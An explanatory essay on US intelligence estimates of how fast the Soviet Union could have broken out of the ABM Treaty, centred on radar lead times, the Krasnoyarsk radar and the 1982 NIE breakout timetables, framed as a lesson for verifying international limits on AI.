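# How Fast Could the Soviet Union Have Built a Nationwide Missile Defense? US Breakout Estimates, Radar Lead Times and Limits on AI

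## What would breaking out of the ABM Treaty have meant, and why were large radars expected to give warning?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from each defending its whole territory against long-range ballistic missiles. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it on May 26, 1972, and it had no end date. An ABM system uses interceptors, launchers and radars to defend against such missiles. Breakout means leaving or violating a treaty like this one and building the forbidden capability faster than others can respond. In the 1980s, US intelligence agencies and the Pentagon estimated how quickly the Soviet Union could break out.

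Much of the argument was about radars. A large radar takes years to build, and satellites can photograph the work, so the United States had counted on seeing new radars go up long before a nationwide defense was ready. By the early 1980s, though, the Soviet Union had finished or was building several big new radars for another purpose, early warning of attack. The agencies could not agree whether the United States had therefore already lost its advance notice of a nationwide defense. Anyone designing an international limit on AI must similarly work out how long a country would need to break out and whether others would notice soon enough to respond.

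### What the treaty banned and what it allowed

The case for limiting defenses came largely from Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s. As the National Academies recount in *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* (1985), McNamara held that neither side would attack if it was certain that the other could still destroy its society in retaliation. If one side built a large defense, the other would be less sure it could retaliate. It would then add missiles and warheads until it felt sure again, at much less than the cost of the defense.

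In Article I, each country promised not to deploy a defense of its national territory or provide "a base" for one. The promise about a base is unusual because it covers things that are not yet a defense. When the State Department (1972) sent the treaty forward for ratification, it explained that a base included ABM radars, or even "ABM-capable radars deployed for other purposes", if they could support a nationwide system.

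The treaty allowed each country two small defenses, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 ready interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept the defense it already had around Moscow. The United States chose Grand Forks, North Dakota, but shut the site down in the mid-1970s because it saw little military use for it. From then on, the system around Moscow was the only working ABM system in the world.

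Several other articles blocked shortcuts to a nationwide defense. Neither side could develop, test or deploy ABM components at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles. Neither could build launchers that reloaded quickly, which would have undermined the limit of 100, or give ordinary air-defense missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles. The rule on air-defense missiles mattered for the Soviet Union, which had more than 10,000 air-defense interceptors by the National Academies' count. Each country monitored the other's compliance with its own satellites and other technical means, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide things from it.

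Either party could also withdraw lawfully, on six months' notice, if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. A breakout could therefore begin openly or in secret. Formal notice would not have helped the other side much if the defense was already nearly ready.

### What a breakout would have changed

One hundred interceptors are no great obstacle to a country with thousands of warheads. The CIA's *Soviet Ballistic Missile Defense* (1982), a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), gives the fullest official assessment from the early 1980s of how much difference a nationwide defense would have made.

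An NIE is the joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, issued by the Director of Central Intelligence. The participants in 1982 included the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, and the intelligence chiefs of the armed services. They did not have to agree. Where an agency dissented, the text set out its "alternative view" and a footnote named the official who held it. In some disputes no position had a majority, and the footnotes list the CIA's analysts alongside the other agencies. The phrase "US intelligence believed" can therefore mislead. In 1982, for example, the head of the DIA thought that the main text might understate the prospect of a widespread Soviet defense, while the head of the State Department's bureau doubted that the Soviet Union could build one that mattered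 before 1990.

The agencies used "nationwide" to describe a defense that protected key military, leadership and arms-industry targets around the country, though many less important places could have been left uncovered. They expected the improved Moscow system, within the treaty's limit of 100 launchers, to handle an attack by some tens of warheads, but a large attack would quickly use up its interceptors. A breakout would have meant well over a thousand launchers.

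The agencies did not calculate how much damage such a defense would have prevented, and they acknowledged major uncertainties about how well it would work. They doubted that Soviet leaders would have much confidence in it against a full-scale American attack. The agencies worried more about a Soviet first strike that destroyed part of the US missile force, leaving the defense to face only a weakened and badly coordinated retaliation. Even a defense that let some warheads through would then have left American planners unsure how many of theirs would arrive, an uncertainty they had avoided under the treaty.

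### How a nuclear-armed defense works

Radars were so important because of the order in which an ABM system has to perform its tasks. One example is Safeguard, the American system at Grand Forks, which the National Academies describe in some detail.

The first step in missile defense is early warning. Safeguard's perimeter acquisition radar detected an incoming warhead while it was still several thousand miles from its target and predicted its path. It was a phased-array radar, which steered its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, so it could follow many objects at once. A large phased-array radar (LPAR) is a fixed, long-range radar of this type.

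Computers then separate warheads from decoys, discard false targets, and choose an interceptor for each remaining warhead. Tracking incoming warheads and assigning interceptors to them across a defense is called battle management.

The large radar then passes its tracking data, known as handover data, to a smaller radar near the interceptors, so that the smaller one can search the right part of the sky. A radar that tracks a warhead during the interception is called an engagement radar. In Safeguard, the missile site radar took over the tracking, guided the interceptors and handled battle management.

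Safeguard had two kinds of interceptor, both with nuclear warheads. The Spartan, with a range of several hundred kilometers, intercepted warheads above the atmosphere, where its explosion of several megatons could destroy them even if it missed by a wide margin. The Sprint, which had a range of only 40 kilometers and accelerated extremely fast, intercepted warheads low in the atmosphere, after the air had filtered out the lighter decoys. A warhead reentering at about seven kilometers a second covers those 40 kilometers in under six seconds. Everything from detection to explosion had to happen within roughly 10 to 20 minutes, while nuclear bursts from both sides threatened to black out the radars.

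The Moscow system divided the work in much the same way. Two large radars, which US analysts called Dog House and Cat House, found and tracked targets, and engagement radars were at the four launch sites.

Without a large radar to support it, an engagement radar would have had to search for warheads itself. It would have done so with less power and at shorter range, leaving less time to launch interceptors. The American agencies disagreed about how well the Soviet engagement radars could work alone. However, the CIA and its partners wrote in 1982 that the agencies agreed a large Soviet defense would work best with data handed over from large long-range radars.

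### Why the negotiators singled out large radars

The parts of an ABM system differ greatly in how long they take to build and how easily outsiders can observe the work. Factories can build interceptors and small radars indoors. By 1982 the Soviet Union was developing a system with aboveground launchers and a transportable engagement radar that US analysts called Flat Twin. The CIA and the other agencies thought crews could set up such a site in months rather than years. Satellites might have had little to photograph until the equipment left storage.

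A large radar needs permanent structures to carry its antennas, and building it takes years of work in the open. Lead time is the time from starting to build a component to having it work. The component with the longest lead time is called the pacing item because it determines when the whole system can be ready. If a nationwide defense needs new large radars and nothing else takes longer to build, the radars are both the pacing item and the hardest part to hide, which helps anyone trying to verify a treaty.

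Paul Nitze, who had served on the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, later stated this reasoning outright. In September 1988, when he was senior arms control adviser to the President and the Secretary of State, he and Timbie wrote a memo titled *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. They suggested that Secretary of State George Shultz remind the Soviet foreign minister that both countries had recognized in 1972 that large radars were "the long lead time items in an ABM deployment". They added that this was the reason for the treaty's radar rules.

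That is a participant's account, but a late one, and it comes from talking points for a negotiation in which the argument helped the American side. The State Department's 1972 explanation was about capability and did not mention time. The department said that a phased-array radar above a certain power would have "an inherent capacity for ABM use" even if its owner had built it for air defense or air traffic control. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since a radar that could serve a missile defense is a worry mainly because it saves its owner the years needed to build another.

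The American position during the talks is further evidence of this. According to a progress report that the CIA has since released, US negotiators pressed for a veto over any new large phased-array radar above a set power, including radars with no declared ABM purpose, such as those for tracking objects in space. They presumably feared that such radars could later be used for missile defense.

They had to settle for less. The two sides agreed not to deploy phased-array radars whose power multiplied by antenna area exceeded three million watt-square meters, the figure they assigned to Safeguard's missile site radar. They made exceptions for permitted ABM radars and for radars used for early warning, tracking objects in space or verifying treaties. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they would be of little use in defending the interior.

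The exception for early warning was awkward but hard to avoid. Both countries wanted to know if missiles were on their way, and a radar that can detect missiles thousands of kilometers away can also give a defense some information about where they are going. Putting the radar on the border reduces its value for battle management but doesn't eliminate it, and how much value remained became the most contentious technical question about the treaty in the 1980s.

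### When is warning long enough?

The reasoning behind the radar rules comes down to a small piece of arithmetic. Breakout time is the time from the decision to break out to a useful capability. If work on all the components starts at once, it equals the lead time of the pacing item. Detection delay is the time from the start of the breakout to its recognition by the other side. Subtracting one from the other gives the warning time:

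warning time = breakout time − detection delay

Response time is the time the other side needs to take effective countermeasures. Warning is sufficient if warning time is at least as long as response time.

Suppose, for illustration, that large radars take six years to build, launch sites and interceptors three, and engagement radars two. Breakout time is then six years. If the other side recognizes what is happening after one year, it has five years of warning, and if it needs four years to respond, it has a year to spare.

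Now suppose the country already has suitable large radars. It built them legally for early warning, and nobody has broken any rule up to the day it decides to break out. The slowest remaining job takes three years, so breakout time falls from six years to three. With the same one-year detection delay, the other side gets two years of warning. It still needs four years to respond, so it will be two years late.

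In practice, the position would probably be worse than that. The one-year detection delay made sense when the first sign of a breakout was a large radar being built in the open. Once the radars are in place, the first sign may be a few new launch sites or extra activity at a factory. If recognition then takes eighteen months, only eighteen months of warning remain. Building a slow component such as a radar in advance, for a lawful purpose, shortens the breakout and also removes the best evidence that it has begun.

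All of these quantities are less certain than the formula makes them look. Breakout time depends on what counts as a useful capability. An analyst who thinks a defense needs new radars in the interior will estimate a later date than one who thinks the radars on the border are enough. Detection delay includes the time people spend arguing about what the evidence means. A photograph of a radar under construction doesn't show what the owner intends to do with it, and a government may want more evidence before it accuses another of violating a treaty.

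How quickly a country can respond to an opponent's missile defense depends partly on what it has already prepared. It can strengthen its offense instead of building its own defense. McNamara, for example, preferred to answer the Soviet defenses of the 1960s by putting several warheads on each American missile. A country with that sort of countermeasure ready needs much less warning than one that still has to design it.

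The United States had a legal head start of its own, and American officials understood its value. The *Special SALT Brief Notes* (1972), briefing points on the new agreements, list among the treaty's advantages that the radars it allowed at Grand Forks would provide "an early radar base" for later defenses of missile silos. The notes add that if Soviet forces came to threaten the American retaliatory force, the United States could break out of the treaty by invoking its national interest, and would meanwhile have gained time to develop such defenses. A decade later, American analysts worried about the Soviet Union having the same advantage.

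### Putting lead time back

Lead time became a subject of diplomatic bargaining in the dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The radar stood far from the border it faced, and the United States called it a violation of the treaty. By 1988 the two governments were discussing how to correct this, including how much of the radar had to be dismantled.

Washington instructed the US delegation for the August 1988 treaty review to reject any suggestion that dismantling a radar meant merely removing equipment from its buildings (State Department, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*). Removing the electronics would have been enough if the only concern had been a working radar in a forbidden place, but an empty radar building still saves its owner the time it took to construct.

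Nitze and Timbie made the principle explicit in their memo a few weeks later. Any settlement had to eliminate the site's early-warning capability and restore the lead time for building such a radar to what the treaty's negotiators had envisioned. The transmitting and receiving antennas therefore had to be removed, along with the buildings that carried them. The power supply and various support structures could perhaps stay, as long as what remained did not shorten the time needed to build a prohibited radar there again.

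According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (1988), William Burns, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told a group of Soviet experts in Geneva on October 31, 1988, that any solution "must reestablish the lead time acceptable to the United States", which had been the purpose of the treaty's rules on large phased-array radars. He now wanted the foundations of the two buildings destroyed as well. If the Soviet side preferred to modify the radar, he wanted to know how long it would take to convert it back.

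The Soviet experts also answered in terms of time. Sidorov said that the radar lacked the computers and the protection against interference that early warning required, and that adding them would take at least three years. He said it could never serve an ABM system, which would need a new radar, because it operated at meter wavelengths and would not work among nuclear explosions. His colleague Vasil'yev said that resuming and finishing construction would take three or four years. Burns asked whether the various periods ran one after another or at the same time. The difference matters because work done in parallel takes only as long as its slowest part. Sidorov conceded that the figures were estimates and that the Soviet side did not know exactly how long the work would take.

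Sidorov also had a motive to quote long times, because they made the unfinished radar look harmless. The time the Soviet Union had taken to build its other large radars was a better guide.

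## How long did the Soviet Union take to build its large radars, and when did the United States notice?

The Krasnoyarsk radar was one of seven of its type that the Soviet Union started. Only two had entered service when the country broke up, and each had taken nine or ten years to build. American analysts called the type Pechora-class, after the northern town where the first one stood. Its Russian name is Daryal. Each was an early-warning radar with its transmitter and receiver in separate buildings, between 800 meters and 2.7 kilometers apart. The receiver building was 86 meters high with a sloping face.

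Declassified American reports show what satellites photographed and what analysts expected to follow. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, used Soviet officers' memoirs and the Russian military press to date when the radars began operating. These sources often use different names for the same radar. American photo-interpreters called the Krasnoyarsk radar Abalakovo, while Podvig calls it Yeniseysk. The interpreters also used Lyaki for Gabala, in Azerbaijan, and Sary-Shagan for Balkhash, in Kazakhstan.

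The table also includes two radars of other types. Pushkino controls the modernized Moscow defense, and Mukachevo, in Ukraine, is an older early-warning radar of the kind analysts called Hen House.

| Radar | Start of work | First US sighting | US forecast of operation | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukachevo | By January 1973 | January 1973 | — | January 1979 |
| Pechora | 1974 (CIA) or September 1975 (Podvig) | By February 1976 | Not before 1979 | 1984 |
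| Gabala | Ordered in April 1975 | By 1983 | — | 1985 |
| Pushkino | By May 1978 | May 1978; purpose recognized in July 1980 | 1987, with the rest of the Moscow system | About 1989 |
| Sary-Shagan | About September 1980 | By September 1982 | — | Never |
| Krasnoyarsk | 1981 | July 1983 | 1987 or 1988 | Never |

### Later than anyone planned

In a September 1976 memo, *New Phased-Array Radar at Pechora*, CIA analysts dated the start of work to 1974 and said it went slowly for the first two years. The large antenna was still at an early stage in February 1976 but looked nearly complete by August. The analysts concluded that the radar "probably will not be operational before 1979".

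Pechora entered service in 1984 and Gabala in 1985, both five years behind schedule by Podvig's account, so Soviet planners had been aiming for about 1979 and 1980. The CIA's earliest date was close to the Soviet plan and proved too early because the radars were late.

Podvig dates the start of construction at Pechora to September 1975, after a government decree that April. The CIA's date is a year earlier and may include clearing and groundwork that Podvig's leaves out. Pechora took nine years to build by Podvig's date, or ten by the CIA's.

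Even replacing its existing missile defense system around Moscow, within treaty limits, took the Soviet Union about eleven years. The CIA's *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities* (1983) gives the interpreters' chronology. Crews were clearing ground for the Pushkino radar by May 1978. They began dismantling the old launchers in mid-1979 and had removed half of the 64 by the end of the year. The first new launch silo appeared in December 1980. In 1983, 68 silos were under construction at six sites. None worked yet, although five of the sites were converted from existing missile bases.

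In the mid-1980s the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* said the modernized system could be fully operational in 1987. The Pushkino radar reached full capability around 1989, according to Podvig.

The record offers little evidence that Soviet builders routinely finished such projects in five or six years, but it doesn't prove that they couldn't have built faster. The Moscow work may have been slow because it wasn't urgent, and a government that had decided to break out of the treaty would have hurried.

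### Dating a building site from photographs

Satellite photographs are dated, so interpreters knew exactly when they had first seen a site. To tell when construction had begun, they also needed earlier photographs of the same ground. At Krasnoyarsk, construction was already half done in the first photograph, so they had to infer the start date by comparison.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) describes the radar's construction as seen in satellite photographs. The center studied such photographs for the American intelligence agencies. In the first image, the frame of the transmitter building was complete, but parts of the walls and roof were still open. Crews had stacked the transmitting modules about three-quarters of the way up the antenna face. Cloud hid the receiver until a later image, which showed about 90 percent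 of its frame up and crews fixing beams to the face to hold the receiving modules.

The interpreters then compared Krasnoyarsk with similar radars at the same stage of construction. By January 1984 its transmitter looked like Pechora's in March 1977, about two and a half years after work had started there. It also looked like Sary-Shagan's in September 1982, about two years after pictures first showed scarred ground at that site. They therefore judged that Krasnoyarsk had been under construction for two to two and a half years.

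The method assumes that crews at different sites work at the same pace, but the receiver gave reason to doubt this. It matched Pechora's receiver at 15 to 21 months of construction and Sary-Shagan's at about a year, so it looked much younger than the transmitter next door. The center explained that if crews had started both buildings together, the receiver was 6 to 12 months behind the usual pace. The photographs were also consistent with the other possibility, that crews might equally have started the receiver later.

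An error in the older site's start date also carries over to the estimate for the new one. If Pechora was begun in September 1975, its transmitter took only 18 months to reach the stage used for comparison, which would put the start of Krasnoyarsk a year later. Sary-Shagan is the safer comparison because its start date came from pictures of the ground.

The center estimated that the radar had been under construction for two to two and a half years when it was first identified in July 1983, but the center based this on the construction stages in its latest pictures, taken some months later. Counting back from the later date puts the start in the second half of 1981, so the radar would have been under construction for one and a half to two years when the Americans found it. The evidence only supports a start date of about 1981.

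The interpreters also compared radars to help decide what a site was for. The antenna faces at Krasnoyarsk leaned back 20 degrees, as they did on the other Pechora-class radars and on the Hen House early-warning radars. The angle was 25 degrees on the two older Moscow battle-management radars and 30 degrees at Pushkino. The center therefore assessed Krasnoyarsk as an early-warning radar.

### From a finished building to a working radar

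A photograph shows walls, roofs and antenna faces. It doesn't show whether the computers behind them work.

Mukachevo gives the clearest measure of the time between finishing a radar's exterior and putting it into operation. It was the last radar of a type the Soviet Union already knew how to build. The interpreters first saw it under construction in January 1973 and judged it externally complete by May 1976. It went into operation on January 16, 1979, so the building took at least three years and four months, and the remaining work took another two years and eight months.

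The gap was far longer at Pechora, the first radar of a new type. Its receiving antenna looked nearly complete in August 1976, about eight years before the radar entered service. Podvig cites Yuri Votintsev, a Soviet general, on serious trouble with the data-processing hardware and software. Early warning demands a lot of both, because the computers have only minutes to determine from radar echoes whether an attack is under way, and a false alarm could be catastrophic.

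Dates for the first Soviet early-warning system can differ by six years, depending on what "operational" means. The Soviet military accepted the system for service in August 1970, but Votintsev wrote that it became fully operational only in 1976.

The National Photographic Interpretation Center forecast only that the Krasnoyarsk radar could be externally complete by 1986, a prediction that photographs of similar buildings could support. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site—Arms Issue Symbol* (1985) went further and predicted that the radar would be operating in 1987, while Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, reported a date of 1988 from a secret government study. In September 1987, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* still described the radar as "unfinished." A year later, according to Sidorov's account in Geneva, it still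 lacked suitable computers.

### Why Krasnoyarsk went unseen for about two years

In October 1982 the CIA and the other agencies wrote that the radars for the interior network that a nationwide defense might need "have not yet been observed to be under construction". This was accurate because the agencies had not observed any, but a large radar had already been under construction in the interior for roughly a year or more, about 760 kilometers from the nearest border.

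The Los Angeles Times gave the usual explanation for the late discovery, which was cloud and "the long Arctic night over Siberia." Cloud did get in the way, covering half of the site in the first picture. The Arctic night is less convincing, because the coordinates in the interpreters' reports put the radar just below 58 degrees north, roughly level with northern Scotland, where even the shortest day has more than six hours of light. Pechora is farther north, at 65 degrees, yet the Americans had pictures of that site within about two years of the earliest date for the start of construction.

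A better explanation is that satellites have two different jobs, revisiting known sites (surveillance) and looking over huge territories for unknown ones (search). National Reconnaissance (2012), a journal on American spy satellites, distinguishes Gambit, which took very detailed pictures for surveillance, from Hexagon, which searched broad areas. The Space Review counts twenty Hexagon launches between 1971 and 1986, little more than one a year, and the last rocket exploded above the launch pad.

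Surveillance around Moscow detected new missile silos within months of the start of construction. At one base, interpreters saw no construction in October 1980 and found new silos in late February 1981. At another, they identified silos in January 1983 and thought that work had probably begun only late in 1982. At Krasnoyarsk, however, nobody had a reason to keep photographing the forest where the radar was built, because analysts expected new early-warning radars to be on the border, as the treaty required.

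Once the site was on the list, the center was able to describe its condition in about half a dozen images over roughly the next six months.

An earlier picture might have helped less than it seems, though. Cleared ground was visible in May 1978 at Pushkino, in one of the most closely watched areas of the Soviet Union, but although the interpreters knew about the site, they couldn't identify the facility's function until July 1980. By July 1983 they knew of four other Pechora-class radars, and Krasnoyarsk was far enough along to resemble them, so they recognized it quickly. Hamm's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, a Heritage Foundation paper calling for a tougher American response, cites a newspaper column on the new radar dated July 27 of that year.

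The delay in discovery consists of the wait until a site becomes recognizable and the wait for a clear picture after that. Suppose a large radar becomes recognizable one year after crews break ground, and search satellites get one clear picture of each part of Siberia a year. The United States would then discover the radar one to two years after construction starts, or eighteen months on average. Searching more often would shorten only the second wait, so even constant satellite coverage would leave a delay of one year.

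### How much warning was left?

The Pentagon stressed that the Krasnoyarsk radar might be a "long lead time element" in a nationwide defense, according to *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986). We can apply the warning-time formula to this radar alone, leaving aside everything else a defense would need. If construction began in mid-1981 and the United States discovered the radar in July 1983, the detection delay was two years.

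With a short build time of five years, which is what the CIA's earliest date for Pechora implied, the radar works in mid-1986:

5 years − 2 years = 3 years of warning

With a long build time of ten years, which is what Pechora actually took if work began in 1974, it works in mid-1991:

10 years − 2 years = 8 years of warning

The forecasts of 1987 and 1988 fall between these two build times, at roughly four or five years. If the United States needed four years to respond, it would finish a year late under the short build time and four years early under the long one.

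Warning time runs from the the day a radar is discovered to the day it works, so it depends less on when construction began than on how much work remained when the United States found the site in July 1983. Finding it a year earlier would have added one year of warning, whereas the uncertainty about how long the remaining work would take amounted to five years.

Analysts had no good way to resolve that doubt because no Pechora-class radar had entered service by July 1983. Pechora itself was in its eighth or ninth year, which was strong evidence against the five-year figure. But its problems were those of a first model, and engineers who had fixed the computers once might have needed far less time at the next site. Anyone planning for the worst case had to take three years seriously, even though the evidence suggested it would take longer.

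Early warning also helps only if a government acts on it. Gertz reported that the American commissioner at the treaty's consultative body asked the Soviet side to stop construction while the two governments resolved the dispute. His Soviet counterpart called the charge "groundless" and refused. Construction continued, which used up some of the warning time.

### The radar that comes in modules

Russia's later radars suggest that build times can fall substantially, although all of these calculations treat them as uncertain but fixed by engineering. In August 2013 a Russian Defense Ministry spokesman announced the start of work on a new Voronezh early-warning radar near Orsk. Crews assemble this type of radar on site from container-sized, factory-made modules, and it needs little supporting infrastructure. The spokesman said that this had cut deployment time from five to nine years down to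 12 to 18 months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Begins Construction of New Anti-Missile Radar* (2013).

The claim of 18 months came from an official advertising a product, and the results are mixed. Russian strategic nuclear forces (2017), a website that Podvig runs, reported on three radars whose construction began in 2013 and 2014, at Orsk, Barnaul and Yeniseysk. All three went on combat duty in December 2017, more than four years after construction began at Orsk. However, Russian strategic nuclear forces (2014) reported that Barnaul and Yeniseysk had already reached what the military called "experimental combat" duty in December 2014. By that standard, 18 months is about right.

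The date when the first Voronezh radar, at Lekhtusi near St. Petersburg, became operational varies by more than five years depending on the standard used. According to headings in the *Blog archive* of the website Russian strategic nuclear forces, it "entered service" in December 2006, the military accepted it in December 2009, and it began combat duty in February 2012.

Not every Voronezh radar goes up quickly. At Olenegorsk, in the far northwest, construction was under way by August 2016, and a senior officer expected the radar to start work in 2022, according to Russian strategic nuclear forces (2019). In August 2026, Russian strategic nuclear forces (2026) still listed its status as uncertain, because the newest Google Earth image dated from 2021 and showed a largely completed facility. Outside observers now have their own satellite photographs but, like the interpreters of the 1980s,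 they can see the building and can't tell whether the radar works.

Even four years is less than half the time Pechora took, and the quickest cases are much shorter. Building in modules also moves much of the work into factories, where satellites can't see it. With an 18-month build and the same two-year detection delay as at Krasnoyarsk, the radar would have been running for six months before anyone found it.

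## How quickly did US intelligence think a nationwide defense could be built?

Factory-made parts had already complicated American estimates by the late 1970s, when the Soviet Union was developing the ABM system with the transportable Flat Twin radar. In a February 1978 report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on Soviet compliance with the 1972 arms agreements, the State Department judged that one complete site of the new system would take about half a year to build and a nationwide system would take years.

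The report was meant to calm critics of arms control. According to the Heritage Foundation's skeptical reply, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), officials also said that the United States would discover, in time to respond, any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance.

A single site can take half a year to build, but a nationwide system takes several years because a country can work on only so many sites at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a nationwide defense needs 150 sites and that there are enough crews to build 25 at a time. Construction would take six rounds of half a year, or three years. If each site also needs one engagement radar and the factory makes 30 a year, producing the radars would take five years, however fast the crews work. Satellites could photograph the crews but not the production line, so analysts had to infer the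 radar production rate, one of the most important numbers in the estimate.

President Reagan's national security adviser later asked the intelligence agencies for a comprehensive assessment, partly to help the administration review the ABM Treaty. The agencies responded in October 1982 with a National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet missile defense. It contains the most detailed official breakout timetable the US government has released.

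### Four sizes of defense

The CIA and the other agencies started from four hypothetical defenses, each with 500 launchers around Moscow, five times the treaty limit. The smallest had only these. The second added 900 aboveground launchers of the new, quickly assembled type in the western Soviet Union, for a total of 1,400. The third and fourth instead added 1,500 and 3,000 of the new launchers across the whole country, for totals of 2,000 and 3,500.

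The analysts told readers that they had chosen these numbers to illustrate different levels of effort. Nobody had calculated how many launchers it would take to stop a particular American attack. The analysts also advised readers to give more weight to the pace of building than to the final size of the defense.

US intelligence thought that if either country left the treaty, the Soviet Union would most likely build a defense about the size of the 2,000-launcher one.

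### Three timetables

The agencies disagreed about how fast Soviet factories and construction crews could work and whether a nationwide defense needed new large radars, so they drew up three timetables, called Force A, Force B and Force C. For all three, they assumed that communications networks, nuclear material, warheads, manpower and training would keep up with everything else. The likely bottlenecks were building launch sites and producing components.

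In Force A, engagement-radar production and launch-site construction limit how fast the defense can be built. Outside the western Soviet Union, the timing also depends on when a network of new large radars is finished.

Force B relies on the large radars the Soviet Union already had or was building. Only engagement-radar production and launch-site construction limit how quickly the force can be built.

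Force C also relies on those existing radars, but the factories make engagement radars as fast as the crews can use them, so launch-site construction is the only remaining limit. The analysts also allowed some launchers at Moscow to be aboveground instead of in silos, which take longer to build.

The agencies gave these completion dates:

| Defense | Force A: waits for new large radars beyond the western USSR | Force B: limited by engagement radars and launch sites | Force C: limited by launch sites only |
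|---|---|---|---|
| 500 launchers at Moscow | 1991 | 1989–91 | 1988 |
| 1,400 launchers, Moscow and the western USSR | 1991 | 1989–91 | 1988 |
| 2,000 launchers nationwide | 1993 | 1990–92 | 1988 |
| 3,500 launchers nationwide | 2000 | 1995–99 | 1991 |

All of these dates assume a high-priority program in which Soviet leaders start the necessary production and construction during 1982 and the first launchers beyond the treaty limit appear in about 1985. The analysts picked 1982 arbitrarily. They added that the program could reach full speed a year or two sooner if Soviet leaders had decided earlier.

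Measured from 1982, the breakout time for 2,000 launchers is eleven years in Force A, eight to ten in Force B and six in Force C. For 3,500 launchers, it is eighteen years in Force A, thirteen to seventeen in Force B and nine in Force C.

The first two rows of the table have identical dates, although the larger defense has 900 more launchers. This is probably because the 500 launchers at Moscow take longest. In all three timetables, silo construction determines how long the Moscow work takes, and crews elsewhere can put up the aboveground launchers in the meantime. The analysts noted that the Moscow defense could be ready several years sooner without silos, and a Soviet government in a real hurry might well have given them up.

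Air Force intelligence rejected Force C as implausible because building that fast would compete seriously with other Soviet military programs. The two nationwide defenses in the table differ by 1,500 aboveground launchers. Force C would add these in three years, or 500 a year. Force B would take five to seven years, or roughly 215 to 300 a year, and Force A would take seven.

Work on the new silos at Moscow, the only construction analysts could watch, was much slower. The comparison is loose, because aboveground launchers are far simpler than silos and the Moscow work wasn't a crash program. Still, the Air Force objection looks reasonable, and Force C is better read as the shortest schedule anyone could justify than as a likely one.

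### How much time the large radars added

Only Force A waits for new large radars, so comparing it with Force B gives an idea of how much time the radars add. Force A finishes one to three years later than Force B for 2,000 launchers and one to five years later for 3,500.

The large radars explain only part of that gap. At Moscow and in the western Soviet Union, Force A doesn't have to wait for new large radars, yet it can still finish up to two years after Force B. It finishes there in 1991, the same year as the slowest version of Force B. For both nationwide defenses, it finishes one year after the slowest version of Force B. The simplest explanation is that the analysts gave Force A the most cautious building rates from Force B and then added about a year for the large radars. This is an inference from the dates, but under any interpretation of them, the radars add a few years at most.

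The engagement radars matter more. Without the limit on their production, as in Force C, the 3,500-launcher defense would be finished four to eight years earlier. The aboveground launchers at Moscow can't explain this difference, because the Moscow defense is finished by 1991 in every timetable.

This result is surprising because the treaty's negotiators had treated large radars as the slowest part of an ABM system. The agencies still expected such radars to take a long time. They thought new ones in the interior could probably be ready by the early 1990s, eight to ten years after a decision in 1982, which is about as long as the radar at Pechora took. But a defense with 2,000 launchers also needs many engagement radars and launch sites, and in Force B those take eight to ten years as well. Since all the work goes on at the same time, the large radars delay completion only if they take longer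 than everything else, and only by the difference.

They would have made a bigger difference to warning time. Suppose the Soviet Union breaks ground on a new interior radar in 1982 and the United States discovers it two years later, about as long as it took at Krasnoyarsk. In Force A, the 2,000-launcher defense is finished in 1993:

1993 − 1984 = 9 years of warning

In Force B there is no new large radar to find. Suppose American analysts recognize the breakout only when the first extra launchers go up in 1985. The defense is finished between 1990 and 1992:

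1990 − 1985 = 5 years of warning, or 1992 − 1985 = 7 years

In Force C, the same detection date leaves only three years of warning. By this reckoning, needing new large radars lengthens the breakout by one to three years and the warning by two to four. Detection might have come sooner, since analysts could also have noticed new factories or crews in training. The agencies discussed the signs of a breakout, but government censors removed those paragraphs before releasing the estimate.

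Most of the agencies expected the Soviet Union to rely on its existing large radars at first, to get a defense in place as quickly as possible, and to switch to new interior radars as each one started working. The DIA and Army intelligence thought the existing radars would be enough and saw no evidence of plans for an interior network. The estimate has timetables both with and without new large radars because the agencies disagreed about whether the existing ones, which were on the border, could manage a nationwide battle.

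### A finished defense might not have worked

The completion dates are estimates of when the launchers would be in place, not of when they would make the Soviet Union safe from attack. The agencies had compared single interceptors with single warheads and had not analyzed what would happen when many interceptors faced many warheads at once.

US intelligence agencies disagreed even on some basic questions, such as whether the Soviet systems of the time could tell warheads from decoys. The CIA's deputy director for intelligence thought this highly unlikely, but the DIA and Army intelligence thought it was possible.

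The analysts expected that 500 launchers at Moscow would make command bunkers and other hardened targets less vulnerable to a substantial American attack. But they also expected that enough warheads would still get through to severely damage most ordinary buildings aboveground.

The launcher totals may be too low because they leave out air-defense missiles. The Soviet army was about to receive a new one, the SA-X-12, which could shoot down short-range ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. Most of the agencies concluded, based on some assumptions about its design, that it could also defend a small area against long-range missiles. Air Force and Navy intelligence replied that there was too little data to support that conclusion, and that its contribution would be marginal under less generous assumptions. The agencies expected it to be in wide use by the mid-to-late 1980s whatever happened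 to the treaty, so it could have supplemented a breakout without lengthening the timetable.

Although the agencies were uncertain how well a Soviet missile defense would perform, they wrote that its consequences would be so serious that "even a low probability of such an achievement is cause for concern."

### How likely was a breakout?

All of the dates assume a Soviet decision to leave the treaty, which the agencies agreed was unlikely within the next two years or so. In the main text, they put the chance that the Soviet Union would leave and deploy more than the treaty allowed during the 1980s at about 10 to 30 percent, which they called "fairly low, but nevertheless significant."

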